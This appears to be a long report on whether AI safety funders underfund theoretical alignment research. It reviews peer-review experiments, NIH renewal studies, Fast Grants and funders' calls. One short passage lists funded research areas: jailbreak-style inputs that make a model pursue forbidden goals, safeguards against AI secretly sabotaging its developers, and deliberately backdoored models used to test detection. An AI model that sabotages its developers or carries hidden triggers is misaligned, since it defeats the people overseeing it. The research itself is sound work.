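The most relevant survey covered research directions, not funders. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a LessWrong post. They rated evaluations of AI models and interpretability as the most promising and theoretical approaches as the least. When asked what other researchers would say, they predicted this ranking accurately.

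A fund that makes few conceptual grants may simply agree with most researchers. But Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because these offer more tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. In that case researchers and funders would share a bias, and asking more researchers for advice would not correct it. The survey's respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio, the company behind the survey, has an interest in this interpretation because it pursues neglected approaches of its own, most of which it says would fall into the unpopular category of theory.

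Past funding also affects who is still in the field to be surveyed. If theorists had left because they could not get grants, a survey of the remaining researchers would find little enthusiasm for theory. About 80% of the respondents were receiving some kind of funding for their work.

The incentive for taking part may also have influenced the sample. For each eligible respondent, AE Studio gave $40 to a safety organisation, and 40% of the money went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme. One respondent, who saw the survey in the Camp's chat group when the Camp's funding was in doubt, filled it in largely for the donation, despite being unsure they counted as an alignment researcher.

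Interviews have similar gaps. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on conversations with 17 experts, all of whom already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The sample would not have included someone who considered the field but became a mathematician because they saw no way to earn a living from alignment theory.

People who write publicly about funding are also an unusual group. Rejected applicants have reason to believe that the funder could not understand their proposal, because the alternative is that it was weak. Current grantees have reason to avoid criticising funders, especially in a field where a few of them provide most of the money. Successful applicants like Wentworth may underestimate how hard it is to get funding without a reputation.

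A more informative survey would ask everyone who applied to a fund in a given year what they had first wanted to work on, what they proposed, and what they were doing two years later. Comparing the answers of theorists and experimenters would show whether theorists changed their plans more often. A fund could run this survey itself, since it has the contact details of the people it rejected.

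## Randomised experiments on how reviewers judge novel and risky proposals

When a fund rejects a theorist, its records rarely show whether the proposal was weak or the evaluator failed to understand it. Experiments can help separate these explanations by randomly assigning many reviewers to the same proposal, or by changing one thing that reviewers see. Nearly all the experiments below come from biomedical science, so their results may not fully apply to alignment funding.

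### Specialists are harsher on their own field

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for new research ideas on endocrine-related disease and received 150 short proposals. Twelve winners got $2,500 each, and a later phase offered $1 million in seed grants.

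The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as reviewers. About a third had published on the disease, a third hadn't but had co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on care, patients or research. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

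A librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 keywords from the standard list used to index medical papers. To measure how far a proposal was from a reviewer's own work, the researchers represented the proposal's keywords as one vector and the keywords of the reviewer's publications as another, and calculated the angle between the two. They then ranked all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

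Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. After adjusting for each proposal's quality and each reviewer's leniency, the reviewers whose work was most distant from a proposal gave scores 0.86 points higher than the closest reviewers did (standard error 0.33). This difference is about half the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remained after the same adjustments. Scores rose steadily with distance, and the pattern appeared in most reviewers.

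Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Reviewers protecting themselves from rivals should have reacted especially strongly to proposals very close to their own work, and the researchers found no sign of this. But their explanation is still an inference from the pattern of scores.

Specialists may also be better at telling good proposals apart. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest reviewer's score, the average proposal moved by about 32 places. Much of this could be noise, since one score is less stable than the average of fourteen. But adjusting the specialists' scores for leniency and distance made their ranking of the better proposals differ even more from the group's. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists see real differences that others miss, although nobody knows which proposals were best.

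### The penalty for very novel proposals

People often cite the same experiment as evidence that reviewers dislike novelty. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs.

Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Overall, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), a much larger difference than for distance.

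This estimate is weaker evidence, because an experimenter can't make a proposal more novel without changing its content. The researchers instead adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record, and features such as the number of references and figures. They had this information for only 689 of the scores, covering about 49 proposals. Without adjustments, the penalty was just 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), which could easily be chance. More adjustments generally made it larger. A penalty that appears only after adjustment, in so few proposals, depends heavily on adjusting for the right things, though the researchers believe they have ruled out other explanations.

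An earlier version of the analysis, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported that scores fell uniformly as novelty increased. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places out of 150, and doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of this drop. The published paper replaced the uniform decline with the rise and fall, and in it Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel ideas may really be worse on average.

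### When reviewers see each other's scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers become more cautious when they learn what others think. The experiment covered two competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The microbiome competition offered five awards of up to $50,000. In total, 369 reviewers scored 97 projects.

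After scoring overall merit, most reviewers saw an invented range, such as 2–5, presented as other reviewers' scores, and could then change their own score. Compared with reviewers whose score fell inside the range they saw, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Reviewers who changed their score almost always moved it towards the invented range. The few reviewers in the control group saw only their own score again, and none of them changed it.

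Reviewers in the microbiome competition also explained their decisions. They wrote about the merits of the proposal in 85% of comments after seeing lower scores, and in 74% after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism prompts reviewers to look again for weaknesses. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that reviewers may instead have been justifying a decision to follow the group.

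Boudreau also doubts that criticism really moves reviewers more than praise. A reviewer who has given 8 out of 9 has far more room to go down than up, and in the computational competition the highest scorers only ever saw lower scores. The difference nearly disappears among reviewers who gave middling scores and could have seen either kind:

| Comparison | Change after lower scores | Change after higher scores | Difference in size |
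| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores | −0.76 | +0.45 | 0.31 |
| Middling scores | −0.63 | +0.56 | 0.06 |
| Middling scores, same starting score | −0.66 | +0.50 | 0.16 |
| Middling scores, same starting score and same reviewer | −0.91 | +0.51 | 0.40 |

The last two rows, from Lane and colleagues' own stricter comparisons, support their conclusion more than the row Boudreau chose does. But their standard errors are large, and on a rough calculation neither difference is clearly above zero. So reviewers do follow each other's scores, but it's uncertain whether low scores influence them more than high ones.

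This could change which projects get funded. Where the invented range happened to match the other reviewers' real scores, four of the top ten projects in one competition and two of the top five in the other would have lost their places. However, Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were, so they did not show that the projects that lost out were bolder than their replacements.

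### Specific risks and vague benefits

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, looked at risk more directly. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two short summaries of imaginary grant applications, written as if a colleague were presenting them to a panel. One summary described an excellent project with no weaknesses. The other described a project with a risky method, an inexperienced lead researcher, or both, assigned at random.

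When the researcher was inexperienced, 65% of reviewers gave the project a worse overall score than they gave the excellent project. The figure was 79% when the method was risky and 88% when the project had both weaknesses. Reviewers also gave lower marks to the research environment, although its description was the same in every summary. Their scores for significance and innovation affected the overall score less when the project was risky.

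Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks affect scores more than strengths do. But they deliberately varied only the risks, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would have scored a risky project that also promised much more. The summaries also described risks more precisely than benefits. Reviewers learned that toxicity in the first stage would stop the rest of the project, while the summaries described the benefit only as a "high potential for translational impact". The researchers acknowledge that this difference in detail may have contributed to the result.

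*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found the same spillover from weaknesses to unrelated criteria. It used the same kind of summaries, so it adds little independent support. Reviewers also agreed less about flawed proposals. The share who gave the most common score roughly halved on the criteria where the researchers had weakened the proposals.

Choosing more risk-tolerant reviewers might not help. Gallo and Schmaling used a questionnaire on openness to experience as a stand-in for risk tolerance, and the results did not predict overall scores. They suspect the questionnaire was a poor measure. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted completed the study.

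### How much scientists value disagreement

Since reviewers disagree more about risky proposals, a funder that ranks projects by average score may overlook ones that a few reviewers love. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked whether scientists would rank projects differently. They recruited 313 researchers who had received grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which bases most funding decisions on average scores. Participants ranked projects for funding in sets of four. Each project had a real title and abstract but thirty invented reviewer scores, shown with their average and spread.

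The scientists cared mostly about a project's average score, though they also liked some disagreement in the scores. Raising the average by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Raising the variance by one standard deviation, with the same average, added 1.8 points. Using the scientists' preferences instead of the average alone would change about 5% of funding decisions.

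Participants whose own research was closer to a project more strongly preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about, and those furthest away had almost no such preference. This pattern appeared mainly among people who said they always opened the abstracts, which suggests that understanding the project helps explain it.

Low and high scores had roughly equal influence. This does not support the idea that scientists weigh criticism more heavily than praise, though the participants were looking at columns of numbers, not rereading a proposal that a colleague had criticised.

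Carson and colleagues also asked a separate group of 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten and then drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement than the ones they kept. We would expect this from the model of noisy evaluation when a fund raises its bar, if disagreement is a sign that a project is hard to judge. But the effect was only about twice its standard error, and a larger budget did not lead participants to add more contentious projects.

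No money was at stake in either task, and only 9% of the scientists contacted took part. The researchers also had no data on whether contentious projects turn out better.

### Which findings hold up

Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review at journals, conferences and funding agencies. He argues that the choice of reviewer affects judgements much more than checklists or procedural changes do. He considers it a causal finding that close specialists judge more harshly, but that finding comes from an experiment he led. The other experiments he describes on reviewer choice added an extra reviewer, so none directly repeats his.

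The closest support comes from a trial of 400 manuscripts at three medical journals, described in the same review. Adding a specialist in literature searches made rejection 13.8 percentage points more likely. This could reflect the specialist's expertise or just the extra opinion. Danielle Li's study of real NIH committees suggests the opposite, since the committees favoured applicants whose work their members had cited. Those committees knew the applicants' names, which could explain the difference.

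Boudreau is now more cautious about novelty, calling its relationship with scores descriptive rather than causal. These experiments don't provide causal evidence that reviewers reject good ideas for being too new.

Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at removing unacceptable work than at ranking good work. In a study published in 1981, for example, Cole and colleagues had new reviewers score 150 proposals in chemistry, physics and economics that the US National Science Foundation had already considered. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, yet 25 to 30% of funding decisions would have changed. A small fund may therefore be fairly reliable at initial screening but much less reliable on proposals near the funding cutoff, whatever kind of research it is judging.

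### A single evaluator instead of a panel

The LTFF usually relied on one manager to read an application closely. The experiment on distance measured individual scores, so in this respect it applies better to the LTFF than to a large panel. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, while differences in reviewers' general leniency explained 19%. When an application has a single evaluator, the result therefore depends a lot on who that is. A chair who has seen a manager score dozens of applications can partly correct for general leniency, but strictness only about familiar topics is harder to correct for.

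The tendency to follow other people's scores matters only if evaluators can see them. If an LTFF manager reads a colleague's lukewarm assessment before scoring a project and becomes less enthusiastic as a result, the fund's practice of backing a project that one person loves will protect fewer unusual projects. Managers could avoid this with almost no extra effort by scoring projects before they see each other's assessments.

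Another experiment in Boudreau's review suggests that the LTFF may have lost less than it seemed when its managers stopped discussing applications. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two matched panels at the Academy of Finland judge the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores were at least two points apart on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals. Averaging the reviewers' original scores instead reduced this to 14%. On another measure of agreement, discussion and averaging did equally well.

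But two panels can agree and both be wrong. A theorist who explains an unfamiliar proposal during discussion could improve a decision without making panels more consistent. Averaging also requires at least two readers, and many LTFF applications didn't have that many.

### Medical hypotheses and conceptual arguments

As in alignment grantmaking, applicants to the medical school competition proposed early ideas in a few pages, and reviewers had to guess how valuable the work would be. But those reviewers broadly agreed on the goal of treating disease, whereas alignment researchers disagree about whether theory will help at all. This disagreement could easily matter more than a reviewer's distance from the topic.

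Medical proposals usually also have a method that reviewers can assess. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, the score for the method strongly influenced the overall score in every version of the application. A researcher looking for the right definition of an agent may have no comparable method to describe. An evaluator could see this as a serious weakness, or could give the researcher the benefit of the doubt because there is nothing specific to criticise. We can't tell from the medical experiments which reaction is more common.

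The experiments on distance and on shared scores also hid applicants' names, while the LTFF knew its applicants and relied heavily on references for some theorists. According to Boudreau, experiments on hiding names show that a researcher's identity affects reviews, though the average effect varies by setting. A fund that knows its applicants might therefore be kinder to a famous theorist and harsher to an unknown one than these experiments suggest.

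### Novel proposals and proposals that are hard to evaluate

A proposal's novelty is different from how hard it is to evaluate, so the novelty penalty doesn't show that funders avoid work they can't evaluate. A proposal to try a standard drug on an unrelated disease could contain many new pairs of keywords and still be easy to judge. Most grantmakers might find it impossible to follow the fifth year of a mathematical research programme, even if it contained no new pairs.

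A reviewer's distance from a proposal is a better proxy for how hard it is to evaluate, because reviewers who know less about a subject usually find the same proposal harder to judge. By this measure, the result goes against the common complaint about small funders, since the reviewers who knew least were the most generous.

Boudreau and colleagues also found no difference in the spread of scores between close and distant reviewers. In the model of noisy evaluation, a careful evaluator's estimates for hard-to-judge projects bunch around the average, while the scores of an evaluator who doesn't discount unreliable impressions are more scattered. Distant reviewers may have discounted their impressions just enough to cancel out the extra noise, or distance within one medical school may not make judgements much noisier. Either way, the experiment shows no sign of the bunching that would push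 hard-to-judge work below a high bar.

However, even the most distant reviewers were accomplished medical researchers who could probably follow most of each proposal. We can learn little from the experiment about grantmakers who can't follow a proof at all. They might not be generous in the way a neighbouring specialist is, and might not give a high score to anything they don't understand.

### Practitioners as evaluators

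The medical evidence partly supports the LTFF's use of evaluators who worked in the fields they funded. Specialists whose work is close to a proposal's topic may be better at telling excellent proposals from good ones, and Carson and colleagues found that they are more willing to back projects that reviewers disagree about.

But specialists who score harshly can distort a fund's choices between topics. An effect of the same relative size on the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5 would separate the closest and most distant evaluators by about one point, slightly more than the increase in the fund's bar from 2.0 to 2.9. If interpretability researchers judge interpretability proposals and generalists judge everything else, interpretability could face the stricter test. This would favour theory, as long as the generalists understood it well enough to score it generously.

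Hiring a theorist might therefore help the fund find the best theoretical proposals while lowering the average score of theoretical proposals. If the fund then used the same cutoff score for every topic, it could make fewer theory grants than before.

One remedy is to have specialists rank the proposals in their own area, which removes any harshness that applies equally to all of them. The fund would still have to decide how much money each area should get, which these rankings can't settle. An easier remedy is to give a few applications to both a specialist and a generalist and compare their scores. After a few dozen such pairs, the fund would know roughly how much stricter its specialists are and could adjust their scores before comparing them with the bar.

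## What studies of public and private science funding show

Experiments on reviewers usually measure only the scores they give. Economists have followed real grants for years to see which ones funders renewed and what the scientists produced. These studies cover far more projects than the experiments, but funders did not assign the grants at random, so most of the differences the studies find could have several causes.

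### Which projects the NIH renewed

Many scientists believe that peer reviewers penalise risky research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found little earlier evidence for this belief, so they examined 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard project grant between 1980 and 2015. When a funding period ends, the scientist can compete for another, and the NIH renewed about 45% of these grants.

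Azoulay and Greenblatt measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for factors such as the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap in renewal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme results | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
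| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore the older papers it built on | 11.1 points |
| Changing direction | Combinations of topics that are new to the scientist | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other funded scientist in the same area is studying | 4.0 points |

Riskier grants did worse on every measure, although the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those just below them. The penalty for risk could be larger than these results show, because Azoulay and Greenblatt had no data on rejected first applications, and reviewers may have rejected the riskiest projects at that stage.

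The study doesn't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. For example, a scientist may change direction because the original project failed, and a committee could refuse renewal because of that failure. But the penalty was about as large for scientists whose original proposals had already departed from their earlier work. The data also don't show who applied for renewal. The renewal rate in 2015 was close to the success rate of renewal applications, though, which suggests that most scientists applied.

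### Is the penalty too large?

Some risky projects are poor bets, so even a funder with perfect judgement might renew fewer of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the NIH renews too few.

Early-career scientists and those on their first grant of this kind generally faced a larger penalty for risk. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller one, but the data included few of them. The penalty was also larger in novel areas on two of the four measures. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that funders should tolerate the most risk where they know least, because they have the most to learn there.

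Whether a funder should back more newcomers depends on why it knows so little about their projects. If those projects vary more in true value, backing more of them makes sense. If they are only harder to judge, the model of noisy evaluation predicts that a careful evaluator with a high bar would also reject more of them. The model also predicts that a good reputation helps most when work is hard to judge, which fits the smaller penalty for academy members.

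The other reason is that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally led to papers cited by more patents. Using the test that Arbuzov traces to Gary Becker, Azoulay and Greenblatt conclude that risky projects had to clear a higher bar. However, they compared averages for all renewed grants, not for those that were only just renewed. If risky projects vary more in true value, those that pass will be better on average even when the evaluator is unbiased. In the earlier example with a wide spread of true value (t = 3, e = 2), the projects that pass a bar of 0.8 are worth about 2.5 on average, compared with 1.29 for the easy-to-judge projects.

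Patents are also a narrow measure of success. A mathematical result could matter a great deal to other scientists without any company citing it.

### Novel ideas and very recent ideas

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that more novel grants were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as riskier grants were less likely to be. They measured novelty as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years.

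One of their examples shows how a project can be novel without being especially risky. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed stress and acid. Their idea was unpopular but fairly easy to test, and Marshall drank the bacterium to show that it caused inflammation. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours grow new blood vessels met similar scepticism, but it was much harder to build on, and few scientists took it up for over a decade. Folkman's work is the better comparison for alignment theory, because other people struggled to tell whether it was making progress.

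The advantage for novelty seems to conflict with the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues reported at a medical school. But Azoulay and Greenblatt studied only projects that had already won a grant, so reviewers could have rejected the most unusual proposals beforehand. Tartari and Kolympiris also report evidence of a penalty in *Peer review for science funding*. Scientists with a history of novel work were more likely to apply to a Swiss funding programme but less likely to get money from it.

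Funders may also prefer fairly new ideas to very new ones. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020) measures how recent the ideas behind a large collection of biomedical papers were. The NIH funded novel work more often than less novel work, but with a delay. It funded papers based on very recent ideas less often than papers based on somewhat older ones. Some delay is inevitable, because a scientist needs time to hear of an idea, write a proposal and wait for the money.

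*Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2018), an earlier version of the analysis, found that the NIH generally preferred work based on basic science to work based on clinical ideas. If it had funded both at the same rate, it would have funded novel and traditional work equally often. A funder can therefore appear to favour novelty when it actually favours a field in which new ideas are common. The LTFF's many interpretability grants could also make it appear to favour novelty, since interpretability was a young and fast-growing field.

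Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that the NIH became less likely over several decades to fund projects based on the latest advances, even though it had started programmes for innovative research. Such programmes may do little if they are small. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the NIH's high-risk awards made up only about 1.4% of comparable grants in 2021.

### Why exploration needs time

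The length of funding matters for a different reason. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled a researcher choosing between a familiar method and a new one that will probably do worse at first. The researcher keeps using the new method if it works and goes back to the familiar one if it fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that the familiar method produces a useful result in half of all years. The new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it works in 90% of years, and otherwise it works in 10%. The new method has a 34% chance of success in the first year, but a success that year raises its chance for the next year to about 74%.

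Over two years, the researcher can expect 1 useful result from the familiar method and 0.92 from trying the new one. Over five years, the new method does better, with 2.66 results against 2.5. But if the funder stops paying anyone who has nothing to show after the first year, the five-year totals fall to 1.5 for the familiar method and 1.34 for the new one. Even a researcher who cares only about results, and not about keeping a job, would then do better with the familiar method.

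Bonuses for early success would also encourage the familiar method, because it is more likely to succeed early. Manso concludes that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward later success. A series of six-month grants does nearly the opposite if each renewal depends on results from the previous six months. A small fund can avoid this by renewing grants for people whose first attempt failed for good reasons, if it can judge which reasons are good.

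### Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this theory on American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports chosen scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH project grants have shorter review cycles and require scientists to follow a plan more closely.

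Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, rather than with the average NIH grantee, because the investigators were already exceptional when the institute chose them. They used each scientist's record to estimate how likely the institute was to appoint that person, and gave more weight to those who most resembled its investigators. They then compared how each group's work changed over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in ability.

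The Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also had more flops, and the keywords of their papers suggested that they were exploring new topics. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking more risks. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but not more failures.

However, the institute may have picked people who already liked taking risks. Its panels could also have noticed promise that publication records didn't reveal. Howard Hughes investigators got more freedom, prestige and tolerance of failure as well as longer funding, so the study is good evidence for the whole package but doesn't show how much a longer grant would achieve alone.

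Longer grants may not encourage researchers without secure jobs to take more risks. In a national survey, American academics described how they would use hypothetical grants of different lengths. Only tenured professors were more willing to take risks with longer grants. Most independent alignment researchers have no comparable job security, so a two-year grant might still leave them worried about the third year.

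Long appointments save evaluation time. Supporting someone for five years takes ten decisions if a fund uses six-month grants, but only one if it commits for the whole period. With the same total hours, the fund could spend ten times as long on that one decision. If reading time reduces errors at the rate assumed in the model, this would cut e from 2 to about 0.6, making a hard-to-judge project almost as easy to assess as the experiments in the example. The fund could no longer stop early, but stopping early is of little use for theory that still can't be judged after six months.

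### How well review scores predict results

Expert panels seem able to recognise good research to some extent, so more expertise could help a small fund. Danielle Li and a colleague compared the scores panels gave to more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with the papers that followed. Among scientists with similar records, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 19% fewer papers in the most cited 1%.

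The panels were therefore especially good at identifying projects that would produce highly cited papers, which is evidence against the idea that they favour safe, mediocre work. But the comparison covered only funded grants, so it can't show whether the panels rejected projects that would have done better.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed Li's data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

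These findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point went with almost 10 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by nearly 100 citations on average. But citations vary so much between grants that the scores explained only about 1% of the variation. A panel can therefore improve the average quality of thousands of grants without being able to predict which of two strong proposals will do better. Fang and colleagues also note that newer grants tend to have better scores and more citations, which could make the scores look more informative than they are.

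If large expert panels make similar errors, lack of time can't explain all of the LTFF's, and many of its mistakes near the funding bar would probably have remained even with full-time specialists. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save effort by identifying the top fifth of applications and choosing among them at random. This would also reduce any preference for easily judged work within the top fifth, but it wouldn't help theorists whose proposals were ranked below it.

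Tartari and Kolympiris report that, in Li's study of NIH committees, members were better informed about the quality of proposals close to their own work but also more biased about them.

### Why these measures miss infrastructure

None of this evidence shows whether funders neglect shared tools and data. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied only the NIH's standard project grants. They excluded grants for research cores, which provide equipment and services to many scientists, because those grants are not meant for taking risks.

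Counting papers and citations would also undervalue infrastructure. Fang and colleagues credited a grant with the papers that acknowledged it, but a scientist who uses someone else's software has no reason to acknowledge the grant that paid for it. A tool that helped hundreds of people could therefore look less productive than an ordinary experiment. A funder that judged its past grants this way would probably learn to avoid infrastructure, even if its managers had nothing against it.

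The Human Genome Project shows that a shared resource need not be hard to evaluate. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite it as research that had a very high chance of success when it began, because sequencing methods had already improved, and that scientists expected to bring large benefits. Difficulty of evaluation was not its main obstacle. The LTFF's rejection of Apart Research may have been a much smaller case of the same kind.

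Small tools could be different. A funder can count the users of an established dataset but may find it harder to predict who will use a new one, or how much work other researchers would lose if nobody maintained it. Testing this would require data on rejected infrastructure proposals and on the researchers who would have used what those projects produced.

### Evidence from small, fast funders

The NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are much larger than any fund for independent alignment researchers. Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research, is a closer comparison because part-time evaluators ran it. Its founders report in a16z's *what we learned doing fast grants* that 20 reviewers gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, and four part-time staff worked a few hours a week after the initial setup.

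The programme made its first grants within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. Scientists had to publish their results openly and send a one-paragraph update each month, but they could change how they spent the money as long as they still researched COVID-19. So a part-time funder can still give researchers considerable freedom.

Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of grant recipients. About 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One grant funded a saliva test developed at Yale University. Yale's School of Public Health couldn't provide the money in time, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion.

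Recipients have reason to speak well of a programme that paid them, but the Yale case at least shows that a small fund can support useful work that a rich institution didn't fund quickly. It doesn't show that part-time evaluators can recognise good theory, because researchers could compare a saliva test with existing tests within weeks, and everyone agreed on what it was for.

The same survey asked scientists what they would do if funding agencies put no constraints on their research. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% said they would change their research programme significantly, for example by pursuing more ambitious work, moving to new topics or testing ideas that others thought unlikely to succeed. This is the clearest sign so far that scientists adapt their plans to suit funders, as the model of strategic applicants predicts.

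The figure probably overstates what a better grant could achieve. Only 81 Fast Grants recipients answered, and the question was a hypothetical one about complete freedom. Researchers in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* expected to change their strategies very little in response to realistic changes in a grant's size and length. The constraints that the Fast Grants recipients had in mind also came mostly from conventional funders with professional staff and expert panels, so the survey is not evidence against part-time evaluation in particular.

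Reviewers' time can be compared more directly with the LTFF's. Tartari and Kolympiris report that the US National Science Foundation's reviewers spent about 360 person-years on 51,588 proposals in 2015. At 2,000 hours a year, this is about 14 hours per proposal, not counting panel meetings. The LTFF had three to four hours per application, and that time also had to cover all its other work.

If the evaluators were equally skilled and the proposals equally hard, four times as many hours would roughly halve the errors. In the earlier example, that would raise the share of hard-to-judge projects that pass from 4% to 13%. But the foundation's reviewers were often reading longer proposals for much larger grants, and some of their extra hours would have gone to details that a small fund never asked for.

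A rejection by a small fund may also matter more than one by the NIH. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that winning an NIH grant leads to only about one additional publication over five years, partly because many unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. Independent alignment researchers have fewer alternatives than established biologists, who can often turn to another agency, a foundation or a university.

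## How funders with other staff and voting rules chose projects

If the LTFF supported few theorists because its managers were short of time, funders with full-time staff or different voting rules should support more of them. But on a rough count, theory gets a similarly small share of the money from several funders that choose projects in very different ways. These funders also differ in size, beliefs and applicants, so the count is only suggestive evidence against this explanation.

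### Coefficient Giving's research programme

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published a guide to 21 research areas for its 2025 call for technical safety proposals. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), the staff marked their favourite topics with a star and topics that would face a high bar with a dagger. They encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid topics marked with a dagger and ideally to choose a starred one.

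The first four areas in the guide all have stars, and all four involve experiments on language models:

- finding inputs that make a model competently pursue goals its developers tried to forbid
- testing whether safeguards would stop AI systems that were secretly trying to sabotage their developers
- building models that misbehave on certain inputs, to see whether other researchers can detect or fix them
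- developing new training methods to prevent a model's worst behaviour.

The staff set precise criteria for each area. A proposal to test safeguards against sabotage, for example, should include realistic tasks, a team to build the safeguards and another to design the attack. An evaluator can quickly check for all three, so the call itself makes such research easier to judge.

Full-time grantmakers can therefore also favour experiments, and they gave reasons unrelated to ease of evaluation. They expected models' ability to follow rules reliably to matter more as AI agents become more capable and more companies use them.

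A detailed call also affects what people propose. EA Funds argues that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas the funder already knows about, while open applications bring in projects that nobody thought to request. An unusual theory is more likely to be one of those unrequested projects.

### Nadeau's $40 million and a specialist colleague

The best figure for Coefficient Giving's funding of theory is Max Nadeau's estimate, in reply to Braun's complaint, of about $40 million in grants over the previous year. The grants were for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek higher-assurance safety. Nadeau counted only grants to people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature very well. Many of the grants were made in the few months before his reply, so Coefficient Giving had not yet paid or published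 all of them.

That amount is more than the LTFF gave to all its grantees in nine years. It equals about 11% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, or 4% of the $1 billion it expects to exceed in 2026. The seven conceptual grants in the LTFF's last detailed report made up 7% of that fund's money. Nadeau's definition excludes non-mathematical theory and mathematicians who are new to the alignment literature, and he may have forgotten some grants.

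Nadeau called the figure a kind of upper bound on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambitious research, but he did not think it settled whether they do. He said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on such research.

In another comment, Nadeau described what changed when Jake, who knew interpretability and theory much better than he did, joined the team. He thought they would have made fewer and less valuable grants in these areas without Jake. Jake helped write the relevant parts of the 2025 call, which brought in better proposals, and came up with projects that Nadeau would not have thought of. Jake could also evaluate proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them.

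This is some of the most direct evidence that an evaluator's expertise affects how much theory a funder supports. Nadeau wrote his account while encouraging people to apply for grantmaking jobs, and hiring Jake added working hours as well as knowledge. But he attributed the improvement to knowledge, and suspected his team was neglecting other areas of similar size because it had nobody to lead them. Interpretability benefited too, so a lack of expertise can also hold back experimental research.

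Full-time staff can recruit founders for projects that don't exist yet, which a part-time manager with a queue of applications has little time to do. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes grantmakers doing this and estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start ambitious safety initiatives, takes this approach.

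### The Alignment Project's two stages

The UK AI Security Institute ran a more formal process for its Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals in depth.

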